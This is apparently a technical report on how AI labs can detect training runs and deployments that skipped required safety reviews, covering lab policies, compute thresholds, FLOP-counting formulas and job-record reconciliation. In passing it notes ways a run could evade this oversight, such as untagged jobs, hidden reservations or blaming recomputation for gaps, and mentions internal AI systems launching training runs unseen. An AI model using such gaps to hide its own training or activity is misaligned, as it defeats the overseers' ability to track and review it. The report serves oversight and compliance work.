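# Technical means of detecting unreviewed training runs and model deployments inside AI labs

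## What an unreviewed training run or deployment is

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have published policies that commit them to assessing some models for dangerous abilities before training them further or deploying them. A few laws require something similar. A training run or deployment is unreviewed if one of these policies or laws required an assessment and the company went ahead without completing one that covered what it did. This can be deliberate, or it can happen because someone launches a job in good faith and nobody realizes that a rule applies.

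The tools for detecting unreviewed training runs and deployments without relying on self-reports are mostly ordinary computing infrastructure, such as records of which jobs ran on which chips, model databases, file signatures and logs. The activity they need to detect depends on how a model moves through a lab.

### From pretraining to release

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Pretraining sets most of them by training the model to predict huge quantities of text, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions, works through long problems and refuses certain requests. It includes fine-tuning (more training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). In this report, a training run is any computing job or group of jobs that produces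 or changes a model's weights, whether it is an afternoon of fine-tuning or three months of pretraining.

During training, the software saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, so that engineers can restart from the last one if the hardware crashes. Every checkpoint is also a complete working model that somebody can load and use. Staff test some of them, which is the evaluation stage, and start using some long before training ends. Anthropic has written that it put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use during late-stage training, with increasingly wide uptake. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites this passage and several like it. Release to outsiders often happens in steps too, with selected customers getting access before the general public.

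OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the pipeline into research, in which staff train and test models inside sandboxes (sealed computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work; and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. In practice the stages can overlap, since employees can be using one checkpoint for their work while its successor is still in training.

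### What triggers a review

Lawmakers' preferred trigger is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, which a developer can estimate before a run begins. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a change in training compute, in the compute a model uses to answer, or in the tools it can access can also call for a new evaluation.

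Capability works differently because someone has to measure it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards reports do not address. A model needs adequate safeguards before deployment if it reaches the "High" level, and also during development if it reaches "Critical". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. The group also decides whether the framework covers a borderline model.

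A planned release is the most familiar trigger for review. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as big changes in how an existing model is made available, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

Reviews can also be triggered by date. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A date is the easiest trigger to check, but it is still easy to miss. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (2026) includes a 2024 entry recording that the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to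 six months.

Anthropic's current policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days if a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that it has such a model, not when staff begin to use it, so the deadline never applies to a model that nobody has assessed.

### Four ways a review goes missing

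A training run or deployment is unreviewed if it missed a review that a policy or law required. A reckless experiment that no policy or law covers doesn't count, and neither does a model on day 20 of Anthropic's 30-day window. Where the rule is vague, it can be unclear what counts. Unreviewed runs and deployments also differ a good deal in the traces they leave.

In the simplest case, nobody requested a review. For example, a team fine-tunes a model on a new set of biology papers and starts using the result, and the company has no review record for it.

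A run or deployment is also unreviewed if the team filed a request but went ahead before the reviewers had finished. The filed request can make the work look reviewed at a glance. Commercial pressure seems most likely to produce this kind of case, since a launch date does not move just because the evaluators need another week.

A third possibility is substitution, where a lab runs something other than what passed review. For example, reviewers might approve checkpoint 40 while engineers deploy checkpoint 43, which has had another two weeks of reinforcement learning. Or a run might use twice the compute it was approved for. Labs make so many checkpoints that substitution can easily happen by accident.

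Last, some changes go unreviewed because nobody recognised that they needed a review. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, connecting it to new tools along the way. By March it may be a substantially different system, but the company has had no duty to disclose this if its own criteria treat each step as immaterial. One assessed model can also become the parent of several variants that become less alike over time. OpenAI's framework shows how hard it is to write a rule for such changes. Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a parent below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" do fall under the framework. This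 is a sensible way to avoid reviewing everything, but an unexpected increase will be found only if somebody tests for it.

### Why internal deployment counts

Deployment here includes use inside the company before public release. The best-known argument for this is in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues for the safety organisation Apollo Research. They define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that develops it. They argue that a model may run with weaker safeguards and much wider permissions inside the company. Researchers commonly work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A model that writes the company's code may also reach its computing clusters, its training data and the weights of its successors. The period of internal use can be long. OpenAI, for example,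 had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it.

Much of this was conjecture in April 2025, and Stix and colleagues admitted that no public evidence showed what permissions internal models had. More evidence is available now. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards during tests in which those models broke into other companies' systems. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated from a chart by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five index points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. That estimate is one blogger's reading of a chart, but a lead for internal models is unsurprising.

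Whether the law counts internal use as deployment depends largely on how it defines "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union to see what the word covers. Three federal bills and one from Vermont leave little doubt, since they make an organisation a "deployer" if it operates a system for internal use or, in one bill's wording, "for the entity itself". Others define deploying simply as using an AI system, as Colorado's AI Act does for high-risk systems, without limiting the use to customers. The EU's AI Act separates "placing on the market" from "putting into service", and its definition of the latter includes supply "for own use". A Texas bill defined "deploy" as "put into effect or commercialize", and Stix and colleagues took the "or" as a sign that deployment is broader than sale.

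They claimed only that the texts could be interpreted this way, and they expressly did not advocate creative interpretation. Of the texts they listed in support, only the AI Act and two Colorado laws had passed.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deploying as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone is not deployment. Both statutes still cover some internal use by requiring a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Pistillo, who co-wrote the Apollo report, now calls the AI Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question. One reason is that the Act exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a lab that uses a model to speed up its commercial model-building should not qualify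 for this exemption, but they also describe the key boundaries as untested.

The legal dispute matters less for detection because the labs' own policies already cover internal deployment. OpenAI's framework includes significant agents "deployed only internally" when they substantially advance the capability frontier, and Anthropic's 30-day rule applies specifically to internal models. A bigger problem is that internal deployment often has no definite start date. As Kwon and Casper point out, a model can go gradually from an experiment to something the whole company relies on, with no single event at which a reviewer could step in.

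### What staff reports miss

A skipped review inside a company has traditionally come to light when an employee reports it. Anthropic's policy on reporting noncompliance is a fairly well-built example. Staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy by name or anonymously. They can choose among recipients that include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient is a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, protecting reporters from retaliation and updating the board every quarter. A revision published in March 2026 added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

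The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) noted in its analysis of the policy that the channel takes only reports of suspected breaches of the scaling policy and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Widening the scope would fix that but not the bigger limit, which is that the channel works only if somebody knows that the run exists, that a rule covers it and that no valid review took place, and then decides to report it. Kwon and Casper make a similar point about legal protections for whistleblowers, which help only once an insider has recognised a problem, understood its regulatory significance and accepted the risk to their career.

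The number of people able to report an unreviewed run or deployment may be shrinking. Labs compartmentalise sensitive work so that fewer employees can leak or steal it (Anthropic's published security plans include this), but this also means fewer colleagues know enough about a project to report it. Internal AI systems can now have permission to launch training runs themselves, in which case there may be no colleague involved who could report the run. A gradual change will also go unreported if nobody recognises that it needs a review.

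The channel is still useful because staff can notice that a manager pressured the reviewers or that an evaluation was a sham, neither of which will appear in server logs.

### Comparing an inventory with an observation

Nearly all the technical alternatives compare two records, as accountants do when they check a firm's books against its bank statements. One is the lab's inventory of what its reviewers approved. The other shows what actually happened and is outside the control of the people doing the work. Any difference between the two is a reason to investigate.

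Each entry in the inventory is a signed, machine-readable approval record that states what was approved, who reviewed it, what limits apply and when the approval expires. Let *A* be the set of runs and deployments with valid approval records, and *O* the set that the lab independently observes. Items in *O* but not in *A* are suspicious. Items in *A* but not in *O* are also worth checking. Most will be projects that were approved and then dropped, but if a run definitely took place and the sensors didn't record it, there is a gap in the monitoring.

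A proposal by annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, makes a neat illustration. Before using a checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing, a lab would file its hash with an outside auditor and wait *X* days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The filed hashes and their dates are the inventory. The observation would be the hash of whatever weights the company's servers load, and the test is simple:

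*date of first use ≥ date of filing + X*

Suppose the required wait, *X*, is 10 days and the lab files a hash of the weights on 1 March. If a server loads those weights for ordinary office work on 8 March, the lab is three days early. If a server loads weights whose hash the auditor has never received, there is no filing date, which is worse. Renaming the file does not change its hash. The scheme is brittle, though, because one more step of training produces a new hash, so annawang discusses letting the wait run from an earlier checkpoint that is sufficiently similar. A hash also doesn't show what the model is being used for, so telling safety testing from office work would take a second kind of record.

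The four ways of missing a review look quite different under this comparison. An invented week at a lab might produce the following.

| What the lab observes | What the inventory contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A six-day fine-tuning job on 512 chips | Nothing | Mismatch: no request |
| A reinforcement learning run, now in its third day | A request with no decision | Mismatch: review unfinished |
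| Checkpoint 43 answering employees' questions | Approval for checkpoint 40 | Mismatch: wrong checkpoint |
| The thirtieth small update to a model since its review | A standing exemption for small updates | No mismatch |

The case in the last row is hard to detect because the records all match. To catch it, the lab has to compare the current model with the last version that reviewers examined and check whether the total change since then exceeds a limit, which someone has to choose.

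The comparison is also less reliable when its two sides are not independent. If a researcher types the same description into the approval form and the job label, the two will match whatever the job does. Power draw, chip-hours and hashes that the serving machine computes itself are harder to falsify.

### Preventing and detecting

A lab can compare training jobs and deployments with approval records before they start or afterwards. To prevent unreviewed work, the cluster blocks a job, or the server blocks a model from loading, unless there is a valid approval record. With detection, the work proceeds and the lab later finds the mismatch in its records. Anthropic's 2024 security plans, which it described as non-binding, include both. Requiring several people to authorise access to model weights is prevention, while automated alerts on access and fake weight files left as bait are detection.

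Prevention is preferable where it works, but a gate can stop only the activity that passes through it, and old clusters, rented machines and emergency overrides all offer ways around it. Detection can cover routes that nobody thought to gate, but it comes late. How much the delay matters depends on the activity. A three-month pretraining run leaves plenty of time to notice and stop it, while an AI agent with access to tools can do its damage in an afternoon. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

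More broadly, Anthropic wants to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI systems search them for problems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". The problems it names are security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (human or AI), and training that departs from its published principles for its models. It does not list matching runs to approvals, though the lab would need logs of this kind to do that.

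## Measuring the compute used by one training run

The approval record for a training run can include a compute cap, and some legal duties begin above a set number of FLOP. To check a run against either threshold, a lab has to measure the compute the run used. The lab can estimate either the operations the chips performed or the operations the model needed. These estimates can use different data, so a large gap between them suggests that an input is wrong. Deciding which jobs belong to a run is a separate problem, so it is simplest to begin with a single-job run whose start and end are known.

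### Counting what the chips did

The European Commission (2025) gives the standard formula in its guidelines on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models:

*C = N × L × H × U*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds and *H* one chip's theoretical peak in operations per second. *U* is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. In a large run, *U* is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

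Take a run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that lasts 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 35% utilisation:

*10,000 × 2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

At 40% utilisation, the same run comes to about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference matters in the EU, where the AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. This run reaches the threshold at 38.6% utilisation. The lab can get the number of chips, the dates and the peak speed from an inventory, a job log and a data sheet, but somebody has to measure utilisation, and that measurement determines whether the run counts as over the threshold.

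Big runs lose time to chip failures and restarts, so the length of the run also needs some care. Suppose the chips achieve 40% utilization while training but stand idle for three of the 30 days. Applying 40% to all 30 days puts the estimate over 10²⁵, but the correct figure is 9.3 × 10²⁴. The lab has to either leave the idle days out of *L* or average them into *U*.

If the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission's method applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, *H* is an average weighted by the number of each type. For example, 6,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 4,000 at half that speed average 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

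### Counting what the model needed

The other method ignores the chips. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the arithmetic for each token depends mainly on how many parameters (individual weights) the model has. For a large dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission gives this approximation:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

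*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, including repeats. One model in the Commission's examples was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its *D* was about 10 trillion.

The factor of 6 comes from the matrix multiplications that make up nearly all the computation. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by an input value and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter for every token. The backward pass, which calculates how to correct the model, takes four more. Two of these carry the error back to the previous layer, and two calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. Updating the weights adds very little computation because it happens once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens. If engineers freeze some parameters during fine-tuning, those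 parameters require at most four operations per token because their contributions to the error don't need to be calculated.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is within 1% of the hardware count for the 30-day run, so the two sets of records are consistent.

The formula leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The compute for this part grows with the context, the amount of text the model handles at once. For an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, the omitted compute as a share of *6 × P × D* is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent a token). At a width of 10,000, a context of 8,000 tokens adds about 7%, while 120,000 tokens would double the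 total. The Commission accepts the approximation if the parameters far outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in the context, a condition that any modern language model easily meets. The 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites, uses the model's width in this condition instead of its parameter count, so the Commission's wording looks like a slip.

For a mixture-of-experts model, *P* should be the number of parameters used on each token, not the total. The parameters in these models are divided into groups called experts, and a small gating network sends each token to only a few of them. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full trillion as *P* would give a figure ten times too high.

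Reinforcement learning changes the formula more, because the model generates much of its own training data. It writes answers, software scores them, and the model trains on some or all of the results. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, so it costs two operations per parameter, while training on that token costs the usual six. If *G* is the number of tokens generated and *T* the number trained on, then approximately:

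*C ≈ P × (2 × G + 6 × T)*

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model then generates 4 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning and trains on 1 trillion of them. This uses 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵. If the lab counted only the tokens it trained on, it would get 9.6 × 10²⁴ and conclude the model was below the EU's threshold.

When a model trains on generated data that isn't public, the Commission also expects providers to count the forward passes that produced the data towards the cumulative total, including those for samples the developer threw away. The compute used to train a separate reward model, which scores the answers, doesn't count towards the total.

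Measuring compute used outside pretraining matters more than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and on post-training that teaches models to reason. Compute is also harder to estimate from hardware in these phases, because chips wait on memory while a model generates answers one token at a time, and sometimes wait for a test or an outside tool to finish. A lab that measures 35% utilisation in pretraining shouldn't assume the same figure for reinforcement learning.

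### Where utilisation figures come from

Chips have built-in counters that report how busy they are. The most familiar one on Nvidia's chips measures the share of time in which at least one program was running, so it can show 100% while most of the arithmetic units sit idle. More detailed counters record how often the units that multiply matrices are active, which is much closer to *U*.

Engineers can also use a profiler, a program that records the size and duration of each operation in a job. They can then closely count the computation in the profiled steps. Profiling slows the job and produces a lot of data, so they usually profile a few steps and assume the rest are similar.

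The easiest source is step time. Training proceeds in steps, each of which handles one batch of tokens, and the training software normally logs how long each step takes. Dividing the operations that the batch needs by the most that the chips could have done in that time gives a figure known as model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

*MFU = (6 × P × tokens per step) ÷ (N × H × seconds per step)*

If the run in the example processes its 15 trillion tokens in 250,000 steps, each step handles 60 million tokens and takes about 10.4 seconds. A step needs 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the chips could have done about 1.04 × 10²⁰ in that time, so utilisation is a little under 35%.

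MFU is useful for tuning a run, but using it as *U* makes the comparison between the two counts meaningless. MFU is calculated from the parameters and the tokens, so multiplying it by *N*, *L* and *H* just gives back 6 × *P* × *D*. If someone records half the true number of tokens, both counts will be half the true value and will still agree. For an independent check, a lab has to take *U* from the chips' own counters or another source that doesn't depend on the training team's description of the model.

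It is also hard to estimate what utilisation a run should have had. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), lists among its open research problems how to estimate the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster, and the power draw that would go with it. The paper addresses states that may be cheating, but a lab's internal auditors would have the same difficulty deciding whether a reported 25% utilisation reflects network problems or an undeclared second job. Reported figures currently get little outside scrutiny. *FLOP around and find out*, a post on estimating the size of training runs, points out that legal compute thresholds depend entirely on developers' own reports.

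When utilisation has not been measured, estimators assume a value, and the Commission's examples show how far off this can be. The Commission estimated the compute used to train a language model with about 1 billion parameters from its 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. It assumed a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The architecture formula gives the same answer only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list. The chips may have been much less than half busy, or may have spent part of their time on other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn from. The Commission did not compare its estimate with the architecture formula, which would have shown that the estimate needed a closer look.

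### Recomputation and number precision

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but for a large model these may not fit in the chips' memory. Engineers often discard most of them and recalculate them later, a technique called gradient checkpointing, which is unrelated to saved checkpoints of the model. If the software recomputes everything, it in effect runs the forward pass twice and uses eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the chips do a third more work to produce the same model.

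The Commission leaves recomputation out of training compute, as does the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents large AI developers. Their reasoning is that the extra operations save memory but do not make the model more capable.

A lab therefore has to correct its counter readings for recomputation. If the counters in the example showed 35% and the software was recomputing everything, only six of every eight operations would count, and the total would fall from 9.1 × 10²⁴ to 6.8 × 10²⁴. Someone hiding extra training could also blame recomputation for a gap of up to a third between the two counts. The lab can check this claim, because the run's settings should show whether recomputation was on and a profiler trace will show the repeated operations.

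The hardware count also depends on number precision. Chips can calculate with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations per second. The Commission and the Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Forum argues that total operations are the main driver of capability, though it acknowledges that the underlying workload differs. Suppose each chip in the example reaches 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. If the run used 8-bit numbers at 35% of the higher peak, it would count as 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, although it occupied the same chips for the same month.

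Taking *H* from one precision and *U* from another gives the wrong total. Data sheets list a separate peak for each precision, and sometimes a higher one that applies only if many numbers are zero. If a lab uses the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run but measures *U* against the 8-bit peak, it will report half the true total. The architecture count avoids this problem because 6 × *P* × *D* is the same at any precision.

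### Official counting rules and permitted error

The European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, an accompanying web page, describes them as a legally non-binding guide to enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026. Providers may use either counting method but must document the method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. The result must be, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

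That is a wide margin near a threshold. If a lab reports 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. A run reported at between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be on either side of the EU's threshold. The Commission reasonably allows this margin, partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. A lab comparing a finished run with its approval record has much better data and should set itself a tighter limit.

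The Forum lets developers leave out small parts of the calculation, such as layer normalisation or the gating network in a mixture-of-experts model, if the omissions together change the total by less than 5%. This allowance does not cover errors in measuring utilisation.

| | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Operations at different precisions | Count equally | Count equally |
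| Recomputation to save memory | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating private training data | Count, including discarded samples | No specific rule |
| Experiments that do not feed into the final model | Leave out | Leave out |
| Permitted inaccuracy | 30% of the reported estimate | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |

The Forum considers the architecture count more precise and often preferable, and suggests that firms may start with a hardware count to identify which models need closer attention. Its version of the hardware formula multiplies chip-days by peak speed, with no utilisation term. For the 30-day run this gives 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the real figure. The formula is still useful as a first filter because no run can exceed its chips' peak. On 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a run needs at least 11.6 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a lab can rule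 out shorter runs on those chips without measuring utilisation, as long as it uses the peak for the right precision.

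## Attributing cluster compute to runs and checking it against thresholds

The formulas for training compute assume that a run is one job on one set of chips. In practice, a large run crashes, restarts, moves to another cluster and passes to a different team for post-training. Thresholds apply to the whole run, so a lab has to work out which jobs belong to the run before adding up their FLOP.

### From job records to runs

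The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, records each job's identifier, owner, project tag, number of chips, and start and end times. Cloud companies log similar details about their customers' jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that these companies also track network traffic and energy use, and that some track how busy each chip is. They don't collect customers' code or data, because that would violate their privacy. A lab doesn't have this privacy constraint with its own staff, so it can also log which checkpoint each job loaded and which ones it saved.

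Here are the job records for the pretraining of an invented model, M7:

| Job | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours | Project tag | Started from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-101 | 10,000 | 240 | 2,400,000 | M7 | New weights |
| A-102 | 10,000 | 160 | 1,600,000 | M7 | Checkpoint from hour 200 of A-101 |
| B-33 | 4,000 | 300 | 1,200,000 | None | Last checkpoint of A-102 |

Each job ID starts with a letter for its cluster, because two clusters can both have a job 101. If the lab grouped jobs by project tag, it would miss B-33, because the engineer who moved the run to cluster B left the tag blank. Grouping by checkpoint finds all three jobs, since each one after the first started from weights that an earlier one had saved.

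The three jobs used 5.2 million chip-hours. On chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 35% utilisation, one chip-hour is 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the total is about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training became unstable during A-101 and engineers went back to a checkpoint from 40 hours earlier, which wasted 400,000 chip-hours, or 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP went into the final weights.

Jobs that run in parallel can be harder to link to a single run. Reinforcement learning, for example, often runs generation, scoring and training as separate simultaneous jobs. The lab should add up the chip-hours of all of them, but it may not find a checkpoint that links them, because the training job can send new weights to the generating job over the network without saving a file. In that case, the lab needs to require a run identifier on every job.

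To find a model's total compute, the lab starts from its checkpoint and traces back through the jobs that led to it. If the lab instead merged every job linked to the base model M7, and two teams had fine-tuned M7, each team's total would include the other's compute.

Some jobs serve more than one run. If M7 and a smaller model train on the same synthetic data, the lab should count the compute used to generate that data once in the cluster's accounts, but in full in each model's total. If the lab split this compute between the models, it could bring both under a threshold just by having them share data.

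A job with no tag and no checkpoint link should go into an unattributed pool until its owner explains it. Giving these jobs a default tag such as "research" would remove them from the pool without anyone finding out what they were. Long reservations can also hide individual runs. If a team reserves 2,000 chips for three months and runs its own scheduler inside the reservation, the central records show one large job. The lab then needs the inner scheduler's records too, or it must treat the whole reservation as a single run.

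*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would work without the scheduler's records. A tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip would sign statements about what the chip did. Software could combine signed statements from many machines into one claim, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train.

### The triggers to check

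The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission reasons that providers can anticipate reaching the threshold because large runs need "upfront allocation of compute resources". The notification has to state the estimated compute and how the provider calculated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

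California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law covers developers who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), so a developer can fall under it before the run finishes. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

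Anthropic used to have its own numerical trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, meaning that the new model had gained at least fourfold in effective compute or accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, so a fourfold gain means that a pretrained model performs as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have if trained with four times the compute.

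A FLOP ledger alone would not have been enough to check this rule. Suppose the last assessed model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain and M7 took 6 × 10²⁴, using methods twice as efficient per operation. The ledger would show a doubling, but effective compute would have quadrupled. Anthropic measured post-training in months because it had no better metric, so a huge reinforcement learning run and a tiny one would have counted the same.

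It was also unclear how firmly the rule bound the company. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic complained that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. A commenter who referred to the company as "we" replied that the policy already required one at least every six months.

Anthropic replaced the rule in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not use a compute multiple to trigger reports. The company publishes an analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, in addition to the regular risk reports and the 30-day rule for internal models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

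Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute to measure the pace of progress. One of its tests for automated AI research is whether progress has doubled in speed. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 9, and a year at double speed would bring a factor of about 81. A compute ledger could supply only the hardware part of this calculation.

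| Rule | Trigger | When the duty arises | Can a FLOP ledger check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to | Yes |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Can begin when training starts | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy | The company's judgement of capability and risk | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | No |
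| OpenAI's framework | Capability that could plausibly reach a danger threshold | Before deployment, or during development at the highest level | No |

### A ledger for one model

After pretraining, the M7 team generates synthetic data and then runs reinforcement learning. No single item reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, but together they do:

| Item | FLOP | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
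| Failed restarts | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | Probably doesn't count | Unclear |
| Synthetic data | 1 × 10²⁴ | Counts if the data are private | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Total | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵ |

Whether the model exceeds the EU threshold depends on whether the failed restarts count. The Commission's method leaves out experiments that don't feed into the final model, and the work that engineers threw away after A-101 became unstable seems to belong in the same category. Without it the total is exactly 10²⁵, and the legal presumption applies only above that figure. But no lab can measure compute precisely enough to distinguish exactly 10²⁵ from slightly more, so a lab in this position should treat the model as above the threshold.

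M7's compute is about a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so the unclear items don't affect whether it crosses. If every entry were ten times larger, pretraining and reinforcement learning would total 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model would cross 10²⁶ only if the lab also counted the synthetic data.

Joining the jobs correctly matters more than either question. If the lab had missed the untagged job B-33, the ledger would show M7 at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.5 × 10²⁴ too low.

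If another company had done the reinforcement learning, it might have become the model's provider under EU law. The Commission's test, as described in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. M7 had used at most 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reinforcement learning began, so the threshold was at most 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and reinforcement learning needed 3 × 10²⁴.

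An alert based only on compute already used would come late. On 10,000 chips at the same 35% utilisation, the reinforcement learning takes about ten days, and the full ledger passes 10²⁵ on the ninth day. A forecast alert uses the budgets in the approval records as well:

*forecast = FLOP used so far + FLOP still to come under approved and requested budgets*

When the team submits the reinforcement learning job with a budget of 3 × 10²⁴, the ledger already holds 7.5 × 10²⁴. This brings the forecast to 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the alert fires before the job starts. The EU's two-week notification period probably begins then too, because the lab can now expect to cross the threshold. If the lab had budgeted the whole project before pretraining, the forecast would already have been 10²⁵, even with no allowance for failed work.

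The alert level should be lower than the legal threshold because the estimate can be wrong. Given the Commission's 30% margin, 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a sensible level. The lab also has to update the forecast whenever a job overruns or restarts, since compute budgets rarely account for failures.

### Accounting for the whole cluster

A ledger for one model includes only jobs that the lab knows about. To look for a hidden run, the lab can compare the total compute its chips could have performed with the total its staff declared.

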